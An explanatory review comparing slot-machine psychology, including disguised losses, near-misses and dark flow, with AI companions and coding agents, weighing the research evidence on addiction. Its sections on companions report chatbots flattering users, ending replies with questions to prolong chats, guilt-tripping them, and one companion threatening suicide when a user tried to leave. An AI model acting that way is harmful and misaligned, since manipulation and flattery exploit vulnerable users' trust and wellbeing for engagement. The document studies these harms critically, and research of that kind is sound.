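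On some machines, disguised losses are more common than real wins. Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010), in *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*, used a freedom of information request to get the design documents for the game Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, and analysed all 259 million possible results. With a bet on one line, 5.1% of spins were wins and none were disguised losses. With a bet on all 15 lines, 14.2% were wins and 18.4% were disguised losses. Schottler Consulting's *Literature review of the impact of EGM characteristics on gambling harm* (2019) also puts the share of disguised losses on Australian machines at about 18%.

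Spreading a bet over more lines changes what the player sees and hears, even if the average return stays the same. In *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, Dixon, Stange and colleagues (2017) had regular slot players at an Ontario casino play 250 spins on each of two simulated games. Both games cost 20 cents a spin and paid back 92.4% of stakes, but one put the whole stake on a single line and the other divided it among 20 lines.

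| Result of a 20-cent spin | Single-line game | 20-line game |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing back | 237 | 168 |
| 1–19 cents back (disguised loss) | 0 | 49 |
| 21–80 cents back | 2 | 21 |
| $1 or more back | 11 | 12 |

The 20-line game played celebratory feedback on 82 spins, 33 of which made money, while the single-line game did so on 13, all of them real wins. The 20-line game's wins were smaller, averaging $1.23 compared with $3.55. About three-quarters of the players preferred the 20-line game. The disguised losses may not be the reason for this preference, because that game also had more than twice as many real wins.

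Playing more lines also makes payouts more frequent without making the reels spin faster. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* describes a simulation of another slot game, which returned credits once every 6.5 spins on one line and once every 2.1 spins on 20. At one spin every 2.5 seconds, that shortens the average wait for a payout from about 16 seconds to about five.

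If players take every payout for a win, the theory of prediction error implies that each spin also becomes more surprising. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the average surprise per spin in the casino experiment's 20-line game is 0.23 for a player who recognises the 33 real wins and 0.44 for one who counts all 82 celebrations as wins.

### Whether players are fooled

Players overestimate how often they won when some losses are disguised as wins. In *"Losses disguised as wins" in electronic gambling machines contribute to win overestimation*, Myles, Bennett and colleagues (2023) showed 940 people one of two short videos of slot play and asked how many times the machine had paid more than the bet. The correct answer was two for both videos, but one also contained three disguised losses. People who saw that video answered 3.02 on average, compared with 2.14 for the others. If everyone had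 counted all three disguised losses as wins, the average would have been about five, so viewers counted just under one of the three on average. Gamblers at both high and low risk of problems made the error.

That experiment was useful partly as an independent check. Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, had found 11 studies of disguised losses, nine of them from Canada. Five of the 11 reported that players overestimated their wins.

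The physiological evidence is more mixed. In the Lobstermania study, 40 students who were new to slot machines played while researchers measured their skin conductance, which rises when people sweat with excitement. It rose about as much after disguised losses as after wins, and less after ordinary losses. But the students' hearts slowed noticeably only after real wins. A brief slowing of the heart is a sign of attention, so at some level the students may have registered the difference between real wins and disguised losses.

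In the casino experiment, a sensor hidden under the spin button measured how hard players pressed. They pressed about as hard after a disguised loss as after a small win, and more gently after an ordinary loss. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory measured how long players paused when the machine paid them two cents, which was a one-cent gain on a one-cent bet but an 18-cent loss on a 20-cent bet. The pauses were similar in both cases, and longer than after ordinary losses. Players therefore seem to react to the payout rather than their net gain, although some of the pause may be time spent watching the animation.

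Myles, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Losses disguised as wins evoke the reward-positivity event-related potential*, recorded electrical brain activity in 32 people. The reward positivity, a signal that one prominent theory links to better-than-expected outcomes, was more positive after disguised losses than after clear losses.

Peterburs and colleagues in 2013 and Lole and colleagues in 2014, however, reported null results, and Barton and colleagues found no consistent effect on heart rate across three studies. *Do pupillary responses during authentic slot machine use reflect arousal* is harder to interpret, because experienced gamblers' pupils did not widen significantly after either disguised losses or real wins. The measure may have been too insensitive to tell the two apart, though it did detect a response to free-spin bonuses.

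*An empirical real-world study of losses disguised as wins* (2016) analysed account data on just over two million bets that 8,636 people made in a single day. Players were more likely to continue after a disguised loss than after an ordinary one, and most likely to continue after a real win. This fits the idea that the celebration encourages them. But a disguised loss also returns part of the bet, and players who run out of credit have to stop. The account data can't separate the effect of the celebration from the effect of the money returned.

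Players can evidently recognise disguised losses as losses when a sound or an explanation marks them as such. Myles, Bennett and Newall (2026), in *Cue the sad trombone*, describe several earlier attempts to stop players mistaking these losses for wins. A short video explaining disguised losses prevented the error. Playing the same negative sound after disguised and ordinary losses reduced it substantially, but leaving disguised losses silent made little difference. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, found that negative sounds also made players' pauses after disguised losses more like their pauses after ordinary ones. *Cue the sad trombone* also reports that many British online slots still celebrate losses despite a ban.

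### Near-misses

A near-miss is a loss that looks close to a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a machine that pays for three cherries. A basketball player whose shot hits the rim learns that their aim is nearly right, but a slot machine player learns nothing useful from two cherries, because the machine picks each result at random. Manufacturers can weight the reels so that jackpot symbols stop next to the payline more often than they would by chance.

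Skinner thought that near-misses keep people playing, at no cost to the machine's owner. Barton and colleagues found nine studies in which near-misses affected people's motivation to continue, and six in which people found them less rewarding or more unpleasant than other outcomes. So a near-miss can apparently annoy someone and still make them want to keep playing. The evidence on behavior is less consistent. Near-misses prolonged play in three studies and had no effect on how much people gambled in three others. One study found larger bets after a near-miss, one found smaller bets, and one found no difference.

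Two of the three studies in which people played for longer have serious weaknesses, according to Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*. In one, by Côté and colleagues, participants saw 12 near-misses and nine wins before the machine stopped paying, and every win came straight after a near-miss. Near-misses don't predict wins on real machines, but in this study a near-miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin, which would give anyone a good reason to continue.

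In the other study, Kassinove and Schare showed different groups near-misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, then removed the wins and near-misses. The 30% group kept playing longest, averaging about ten further spins, compared with six or seven in the other groups. But the numbers varied so widely within each group that a few very persistent people could have produced the difference. When Ghezzi and colleagues tried to replicate these effects in three experiments, only one showed any influence of near-misses on persistence, and in that experiment the most effective rate was 66%.

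Pisklak and colleagues ran their own test with students who played for small sums. After 300 rounds the wins stopped without warning, and the machine replaced them either with near-misses or with losing patterns that began with a mismatch. Among the 178 people who got that far, the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they kept paying to play. Two similar experiments with eight pigeons each also found no significant difference.

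The method may be at fault, though. In a further experiment, Pisklak and colleagues taught pigeons that a signal meant food, but the signal did not keep the birds responding once the food stopped. If even a reliable sign of food can't produce persistence in this kind of test, the test may be unable to detect an effect of near-misses. That weakens the null results, but it also makes the earlier positive results from similar tests harder to explain. Near-misses probably do make some people want to continue, although it remains unclear whether they make people gamble more.

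### The illusion of control

The illusion of control is the belief that one can influence an outcome that depends only on chance. In an experiment Ellen Langer published in 1975, people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while people who had been handed a ticket wanted $1.96. Psychologists took this to mean that choosing a ticket made people feel more likely to win.

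Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion*, point out that people might just like the ticket they picked, or fear they would regret selling a winner. They ran 17 pre-registered experiments with 10,825 participants, committing to their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win. In one experiment, participants received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from one to six. They bet an average of 21 cents whether or not they had chosen the number.

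When choosing a ticket did seem to matter, people already believed that some tickets were luckier than others. Someone who thinks the middle ticket is lucky will pick it if they can and then rate their chances highly, but someone with the same belief who is given a different ticket won't rate theirs as highly. *Click'n'Roll*, an economics experiment that tested both choosing a lottery and controlling how it was resolved, also found no evidence of the illusion of control.

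Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the last of the 17 experiments with 3,064 people in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*. Participants knew that one of three boxes held a dollar and that each was equally likely to hold it. Even so, 22.0% of those who had chosen a box rated the boxes as unequally likely to hold the dollar, as did 22.2% of those who had been given one and 20.7% of those who answered before any box was selected. Unequal estimates were more common among people with higher Problem Gambling Severity Index scores and among those who agreed with superstitions such as the number 13 being unlucky. Mistaken beliefs about chance seem to go with gambling problems, but choosing doesn't seem to create those beliefs.

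Some slot machines offer a different kind of false control through a stop button, which halts the reels early although the machine has already determined the result. According to Schottler Consulting, there is very strong evidence that stop buttons can make players feel in control. The experiments with lottery numbers and boxes did not test anything like a stop button, so their null results don't contradict that evidence.

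### Dark flow

Some slot players describe becoming so absorbed that nothing outside the game matters. Researchers call this state dark flow, which is pleasant but linked to harm. "Flow" is the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in an activity. He usually wrote about its benefits, but warned that people could become addicted to seeking it.

In the casino experiment, Dixon and colleagues measured dark flow with a questionnaire after each game. Players rated five statements, including "I lost track of time" and "I forgot everything around me", from "not at all" to "extremely", and their score was the average rating. Among the 136 players in the analysis, those with more severe gambling problems tended to report more dark flow, with a correlation of 0.57 in the 20-line game and 0.49 in the single-line game. Enjoyment had almost no correlation with the severity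 of gambling problems in either game.

Dark flow in the 20-line game also had a correlation of 0.51 with symptoms of depression. Dixon and colleagues suggest that depressed people tend to dwell on their troubles, and that a continuous game with frequent small rewards keeps them from doing so. This relief would then be rewarding even when they are losing. In support of this, people who expected gambling to lift their mood or reduce stress tended to report more dark flow.

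These correlations are probably higher than they would be among slot players in general, because the researchers deliberately recruited many people with gambling problems (39 of the 136 participants). They also don't show what causes what. Depression could lead people to seek absorption in a slot machine, or heavy losses could make absorbed players depressed.

There is little evidence that fast play produces dark flow. The casino experiment did not compare speeds, and when Harris and colleagues did, gamblers reported more trance-like experiences on the slowest machine. In theory, a rapid game leaves no time for other thoughts to return, and disguised losses help by breaking up long runs of silence. The correlation with gambling problems was indeed somewhat stronger in the 20-line game, but that game differed from the other in its wins as well as its disguised losses.

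### Richer sounds and faster play

Celebrations may also affect how fast people gamble. *Effects of Sensory Feedback on Simulated Online Slot Machine Gambling* reports a pre-registered experiment in which online gamblers and non-gamblers played 200 spins on a realistic simulator. Half of them, chosen at random, got rich sounds and animations after wins, and the rest got reduced ones. People with the richer feedback started their next spin sooner, but they did not place larger bets or report a different experience of the game.

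Sound and animation can therefore raise the number of bets an hour even when the reels spin at the same speed. The experiment can't show whether richer feedback keeps people gambling for longer, because everyone had to play 200 spins, so faster players finished earlier.

Evidence on immersion is less settled. *Bells and Whistles*, which summarises laboratory and online experiments, concludes that sensory feedback increases immersion as well as speed. But the pre-registered experiment found no effect on immersion. Immersion was instead greater among people who had won more money, had more severe gambling problems, or had more symptoms of depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In *Effects of Audiovisual Cues on Game Immersion during Simulated Slot Machine Gambling*, Winstanley and Clark (2025) tested three levels of sound and animation on 156 students, and the results only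 partly supported their prediction about immersion.

### Looking for the same mechanism elsewhere

A disguised loss works because the signal of success arrives at once, while the player has to work out the true value. In other products the true value may arrive much later, or never. If the user can act again immediately, they may not stop to compare the two. This gives three things to check in any product:

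1. How often does a signal of success follow an event that left the user worse off?
2. How long does it take the user to find out what the event was really worth?
3. How soon can the user act again, and do they usually do so before finding out?

In the casino experiment, 100% of the celebrations in the single-line game followed a real gain, compared with 40% in the 20-line game. A slot player can quickly check whether a spin made money by subtracting the stake from the payout. A language-learning app might award points for a lesson within a second, but the learner won't know for weeks whether they remember the words. Some critics claim that AI coding shows the same pattern.

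The third has the weakest evidence. Siemens and Kopp's experiment suggests that speed makes it harder to keep count, but the experiments on disguised losses described here did not compare fast games with slow ones. The Lobstermania players had to wait about six seconds after each result before spinning again, and their skin still responded to disguised losses much as it did to wins. More time may help only if people use it to subtract the bet from the payout.

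## AI companions

People who talk to an AI companion can't calculate a net gain or loss the way a slot machine player can by subtracting the stake from the payout. A conversation may comfort them, make them lose sleep, or both. The argument that companions resemble slot machines therefore depends on how the replies arrive and what they are like.

Shen and Yoon made that argument in *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces* (2025), a paper for CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. A dark pattern is a design that steers people into serving someone else's interests at their own expense. The paper names four features of chatbots that might encourage addictive use. Each has a rough parallel in gambling:

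| Chatbot feature | Closest parallel in gambling | Where the parallel is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that vary, even to the same message | Unpredictable wins | A varied reply may still please the user every time |
| Replies that appear at once, often word by word | A short bet-to-outcome interval, with reels that build anticipation | The user has to read and write before the next turn |
| Notifications | A casino's promotional messages | They start a session but do not prolong one |
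| Empathetic and agreeable replies | Celebration of a loss | The user has no payout to check the reply against |

Shen and Yoon compare the varying replies to a slot machine because uncertain rewards tend to increase dopamine release. But replies can vary in wording and still have an entirely predictable effect. A man who asks for comfort every night may read different words each time and always feel comforted. This is continuous reinforcement with some variety. On a variable-ratio schedule, he would go without comfort on most nights.

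Agreeable replies may be the better parallel, because they can tell users they are doing well when they are doing badly. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes a 23-year-old woman who told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. The chatbot replied that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do". She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often. She could get more advice within seconds, but if it was bad, she might not find out for months.

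The 2025 paper discussed the effects of these features in theory but did not measure them. The same researchers and three colleagues used Reddit, a discussion site, to find evidence of what users experience.

### What people who feel addicted describe

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 posts and comments in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. The researchers found three types:

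| Type | Accounts | What people describe |
|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Immersion in fictional worlds and characters, often in preference to real life |
| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | Attachment to a chatbot as a friend, partner or relative |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Compulsive questioning in search of ever more answers |

The other 110 accounts had no clear type. Roleplay and companionship can overlap, as when a user falls in love with a character in a story, so the researchers assigned such accounts to the type that seemed to dominate.

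Of the 334 accounts, 197 included at least one symptom of addiction. The most common was preoccupation with the chatbot (109 accounts). Conflict with work, study or other activities appeared in 63, failed attempts to cut down in 45, and distress at being unable to use the chatbot in 38. Some accounts included more than one of these symptoms. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and felt physical pain in the chest when doing anything else.

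Conflict and failed attempts to cut down are the symptoms that best distinguish compulsive use from heavy use. Conflict appears in only 19% of the 334 accounts and failed attempts to cut down in only 13%, although people writing a post may leave out symptoms they would report on a checklist.

These accounts are good evidence that some people feel unable to stop using a chatbot and believe it is harming them. They also suggest possible explanations that researchers could test. But the researchers searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so the people they found were likely to describe symptoms of addiction. The accounts also don't show how common the problem is. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in its first two months, and 334 accounts could come from a very rare problem or from a common one that few people write about. Nor can a single collection of posts show that the problem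 is growing, although Yoon calls AI addiction "a growing problem" in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*.

The accounts give little evidence that speed is to blame. Of the 13 people who compulsively sought answers, two mentioned instant feedback as part of the attraction. The roleplay group more often mentioned being able to customise the chatbot (22 accounts), and the companion group more often mentioned its agreeableness (13 accounts). Still, users may not notice the effect of speed. When researchers slowed gaming machines around Sydney, only 14% of players identified the change.

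The researchers also did not find the usual kind of tolerance, in which a person needs more and more time to get the same effect. A more prominent pattern was people opening several conversations at once or using chatbots for more purposes.

### How replies keep a conversation going

People often take having said what they wanted to say as a cue to end a conversation. A chatbot can remove that cue by asking another question. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Participants said the chatbots' replies kept ending with follow-up questions. When one man told his chatbot that its words had made him feel better, which might have ended the exchange, it asked him to describe the feeling and offered to keep sweet-talking him.

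Other messages gave users a reason to feel responsible for the companion. When a student said he was tired of studying, his chatbot asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another participant had to reassure her chatbot every morning that she loved it. While a third was visiting her boyfriend, she received notifications asking where she was.

Some messages pressured people who were trying to leave. One woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her reconsider. When another suggested breaking up, her chatbot threatened suicide. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* describes an app called Cute AI that gives people who try to leave a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, warns users who try to delete their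 accounts that they will lose "the love that we shared".

Users can feel this pressure even when they know they are not talking to a person. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers. One person felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. A gambler who walks away from a slot machine may regret missing a win, but does not worry about hurting the machine.

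Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to keep users, but interviews can't establish what a company intended. Follow-up questions may simply be a pattern learned in training. The suicide threat came from a character that another user had created, based on a mentally ill character in a book. The pressure also doesn't always keep users, since six of the 16 relationships had ended by the interview.

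Chat logs give a better idea of which messages are associated with long conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, not a companion app. A language model labelled the themes of each message, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels by hand.

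After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average for more than twice as long as they did after other messages. After the chatbot implied that it was sentient, they continued for more than 50% longer. Romantic messages also tended to cluster. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do so in the next three messages.

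Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or long conversations may have become romantic. The analysis adjusted for how far through the conversation each message came, but this doesn't rule out either explanation. Halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages, 500 remain, while halfway through one of 20 messages, only ten do. If romantic messages occur mainly in long conversations for any reason, they will predict more remaining messages even if they don't prolong the conversation. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these themes could be a cause or a result of excessive use. Every log in the study contained signs of delusional thinking, so the pattern may be different among ordinary users.

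### Trials of habit and harm

Random assignment avoids some of these problems. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. Because participants were assigned an activity and paid to keep doing it, their use during the trial is weak evidence of habit. Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers asked participants whether they had continued.

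| | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the follow-up survey | 65 | 65 |
| Carried on after the trial | 14 (22%) | 40 (62%) |
| Still going four weeks later | 6 (9%) | 26 (40%) |

The 40-percentage-point gap in the second row is too large to be due to chance. With groups of this size, the margin of error puts the gap between about 25 and 55 points.

The result also counts against the idea that event frequency creates habits. The games were Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword, which each publish one new puzzle a day, whereas Replika answers as many messages as a person sends. If quick, unlimited replies were enough to form a habit, more people should have kept using Replika.

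The trial is weaker evidence about the people most at risk. Its participants had not sought out a companion, and the researchers asked them not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which may have removed much of its appeal. The trial could also easily have missed rare harms. If one new user in 100 became compulsive, a group of 65 would include no such person about half the time. Continued use also does not by itself show compulsion, because someone may do Wordle every morning and be happy to.

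Guingrich and Graziano found that using a chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire for company and support than the games group after one and two weeks (about 1.9 compared with 1.5 on a five-point scale), but not after three. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more, usually for the better. More vulnerable participants, such as those with low self-esteem or mental health problems, did not report larger effects.

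Other trials that Guingrich and Graziano review also found small or mixed effects. In the largest, Fang and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. None of these conditions made a significant difference. People who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. These associations were very small, and because participants chose whether to spend extra time, loneliness may have led to longer chats.

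Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to use a chatbot socially and emotionally for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI as usual. After five weeks, the first group had become more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. In an older study, Croes and Antheunis asked 118 people to have seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks. People liked it less and confided in it less over time. Today's companions are much better at conversation, so their novelty may last longer.

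### A year of companionship

Harm could take longer than a few weeks to appear. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. People who used it more intensively at the start were more likely to continue, but those who used it mainly for companionship were no more likely to continue than those who used it for other purposes.

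Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, but it did predict heavier use at follow-up, which was associated with slightly lower well-being. The researchers suggest that chatbots displace time with other people. In their model, use that was one standard deviation more intensive was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time with people, and each additional standard deviation of in-person time was associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two suggests that displacement might lower well-being by about 0.024 standard deviations for each standard deviation of more intensive use.

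Even with an average that small, a few people could be seriously harmed. The chatbot also may not be the cause. The researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether people saw less of their friends before or after they turned to the chatbot. Someone whose friends moved away might become unhappier and chat more as a result.

The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website where they had been recruited. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they had measured, but the people who dropped out may also have differed in ways the survey didn't detect. The researchers measured how much people used the app, how far they used it for companionship and how much they confided in it. These measures don't show whether anyone was trying to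 stop.

### Whether to call it addiction

Some researchers reject the label "AI addiction". In a 2025 review subtitled *Questioning the "ChatGPT addiction" construct*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux argued that there was too little evidence of negative consequences or impaired functioning to support it. AI addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis, as UBC News acknowledges.

Shen and colleagues offer their Reddit accounts as an answer to the 2025 review, and the accounts do include what the review reported as missing, such as neglected schoolwork and lost interest in everything else. But they can't show that a chatbot caused the neglect. Twenty-two people in the roleplay group mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it disrupts daily life, and some of them had it before they used a chatbot. For those people, the chatbot may have worsened an existing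 problem or become its latest form.

Some users probably do lose control of their companion use, as they say, even though no study has yet established a distinct disorder with agreed symptoms and a typical course. Gambling disorder has a clinical definition and decades of research on patients behind it, while researchers studying companions have several questionnaires but no agreed definition. A person who has tried many times to stop needs help whether or not the problem is a distinct disorder, but calling it one, like gambling disorder, may lead people to assume that the two have the same causes.

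### Getting what one asks for

Shen and colleagues explain chatbot addiction differently from the slot machine theory. In what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, users can get exactly what they want, in almost unlimited variety, with very little effort. One person described building a perfect fantasy world where everything was under control. Slot players, by contrast, can't choose their outcomes and lose most of their spins.

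By the earlier formula, an AI companion would produce much less surprise per hour than a fast slot machine. A fast slot machine that pays on 10% of spins produces about 260 units an hour. If a companion gives 120 replies an hour and 95% of them satisfy the user, the average prediction error per reply is 0.095, which makes about 11 units an hour. Even if only half of the replies satisfied the user, the most unpredictable case, the total would be 60.

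Relief may bring people back to AI companions as much as pleasure does. Psychologists call it negative reinforcement when people learn to repeat an action because it removes something unpleasant, as when a painkiller stops a headache. A lonely person who opens a companion app and feels less lonely has a reason to open it again, even if the conversation is dull. Loneliness came up in 23 of the 86 companion accounts. Gamblers also play to escape their troubles, but a companion may provide relief almost every time.

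The methods that helped people cut down fit this explanation. All four people in the companion group who tried spending more time with others found that it helped, while all three in the roleplay group who tried it found that it didn't. Activities such as writing, drawing and gaming were the best replacements for roleplay users, and 18 of 19 accounts called them helpful. People apparently did better when they replaced what the chatbot had given them. Simply trying to break the habit helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. These numbers are tiny, and people who succeed may be more likely to post.

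Companions do have some unpredictable rewards. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study felt cared for when her chatbot suddenly mentioned a small detail she had told it days before. Chatbots also forget things, refuse requests and turn conversations sexual when the user doesn't want it. One of the compulsive questioners on Reddit blamed the endless variety of answers for the habit. The reward may therefore be reliable from one reply to the next but unpredictable over weeks, because only an occasional message feels special. A user who keeps regenerating a reply until it is perfect would be even more like a slot player.

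If relief is the main reward, whether the companion is available when someone feels lonely should matter more than how many replies it sends in an hour. Delaying each reply by ten seconds would barely reduce the comfort of having someone to talk to at 2 a.m., and might even make the companion seem more like a human correspondent.

People can use something compulsively even when its reward is reliable, as happens with addictive drugs. These drugs also relieve the discomfort of going without them, and if AI companions work in a similar way, some users may find them just as hard to stop using.

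### What happens when a companion gets worse

The partial reinforcement extinction effect, in which behavior that was rewarded only occasionally outlasts behavior that was rewarded every time once the rewards stop, could help tell these explanations apart. When a software update makes a companion worse, users should lose interest faster if its replies had been reliably rewarding than if they had been rewarding only some of the time.

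A simple calculation gives the size of the difference. Let *p* be the share of replies that satisfied the user before the update, and suppose none do afterwards. If nothing had changed, the chance of *n* unsatisfying replies in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the user gives up once that chance is 5% or less.

| Satisfying replies before the update | Bad replies in a row before giving up | Time at 120 replies an hour |
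|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 30 seconds |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 minutes |
| 10% | 29 | 14.5 minutes |

Real people are less calculating, but the table shows a problem with running the test over weeks. Even a user accustomed to rare rewards would have enough evidence of the change within 15 minutes. Slowness to notice it can't explain why someone is still using a bad companion a month later if the reward is a single reply. But if the reward is a whole evening's conversation, 29 disappointments would take about a month of nightly use. Researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as one reward.

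Withdrawing a companion altogether is a different test. A player can keep feeding a slot machine that has stopped paying, but nobody can chat with an app that has closed. Researchers could only count attempts to open it, or see what people do instead. Relief and attachment also predict different behaviour from either kind of reward schedule:

| Main reason for use | If the companion gets worse | If it disappears |
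|---|---|---|
| Reliable reward | Use of it soon falls | Few attempts to return |
| Variable reward | Use continues through many bad replies | Repeated attempts to open it |
| Relief of loneliness | The user looks for something else that helps | A move to another app or to other people |
| Attachment to one particular companion | Attempts to repair it | Attempts to rebuild the same one |

The accounts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected fit the last two rows best. One person had a panic attack when they found the site unavailable. Another described a character as dead after an update changed its personality, and others kept repeating details of their shared past to a chatbot that did not retain them. Some copied old conversations to a new account, and one built a replacement for the whole platform because they could not bear to wait for it to come back. But another said that a copy on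 a different service would not feel like the same companion, which suggests that relief was not the only attraction.

These posts can't settle the matter, because people who quietly lost interest had little reason to write one. OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025 could have been a better test. The company made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu, then restored access for paying customers after many users protested. OpenAI's records could show how many messages people sent before and after the change, and whether those who had relied on GPT-4o for companionship stopped, switched or kept coming back. But the restoration complicates the test, because users who expected GPT-4o to return had a good reason to keep checking, whatever kind of reward had drawn them in.

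## Coding agents and other agentic apps

Some programmers say they didn't notice quickly when a coding agent was wasting their time. This is surprising because a computer program, unlike a conversation with an AI companion, has results they can check, such as whether it runs and passes its tests.

*Agent Psychosis*, a January 2026 blog post by the software developer Armin Ronacher, describes two months of sleepless, excessive prompting after a friend introduced him to Claude. He built many tools that he hardly used, and felt great about some of them before realising that they didn't work as he had thought. He still calls agents "a huge productivity boost".

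### Thomas's argument about dark flow

Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI, often without reading the code. In *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, Thomas (2026) uses Ronacher's experience to argue that AI coding can produce dark flow, the harmful absorption researchers have studied in slot machine players. Thomas works at an AI company and uses AI every day, but is cautious about vibe coding.

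She draws three parallels with gambling. First, the feedback is misleading. An agent's visible effort and the amount of code it produces feel like progress, much as a slot machine's tune feels like a win, but people may discover weeks later that the code is full of bugs or hard to change. Second, she argues that vibe coding blurs the match between challenge and skill that real flow requires. Third, she argues that it gives people a false sense of control. For example, an agent may offer a choice of designs that the programmer wouldn't have come up with alone.

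Thomas draws an analogy but doesn't test it. Researchers could give programmers the questionnaire that Dixon and colleagues used with slot players, but a high score would not be enough to support the analogy, because programmers were losing track of time long before AI. Her argument depends more on whether the feedback misleads programmers.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Thomas's main evidence is a trial from early 2025 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks in advance, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them 20% faster.

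The tools in that trial are long out of date. METR (2026) reported in February on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, later | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
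| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks developers probably work faster with AI now, but calls its data unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

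Developers may have sensible reasons for refusing to work without AI, even if the refusal looks like dependence. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The original gap of almost 40 percentage points shows that developers can badly misjudge their speed, but the second experiment leaves open whether they still do.

### What the extra code is worth

Output records don't depend on programmers' own impressions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Active developers averaged 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The paper's main estimate is that each developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about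 1.5, and that company-wide changes account for the rest of the increase.

The median request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that someone later reversed did not go up. An increase would be one likely sign that much of the new code was a loss disguised as a win.

But the share of pull requests that a human reviewed for problems fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review filled much of the gap. Counting reversals also misses bugs that developers fix in a later change, and code that works but is hard to maintain. He et al. acknowledge that their checks don't show how much the added code was worth.

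Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined later stages of software production, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing it for release.

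By those figures, a developer who used to make 100 commits and 10 releases now makes 280 commits and 13 releases, or more than twice as many commits per release. Each commit may feel like an achievement, so the feeling of progress could grow much faster than the output that reaches users. The extra commits aren't necessarily wasted, because a release may contain more than it used to.

App store data provide a rougher check on whether people want the results. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience, which resembles Ronacher's pile of unused tools. The data don't cover software that companies build for themselves.

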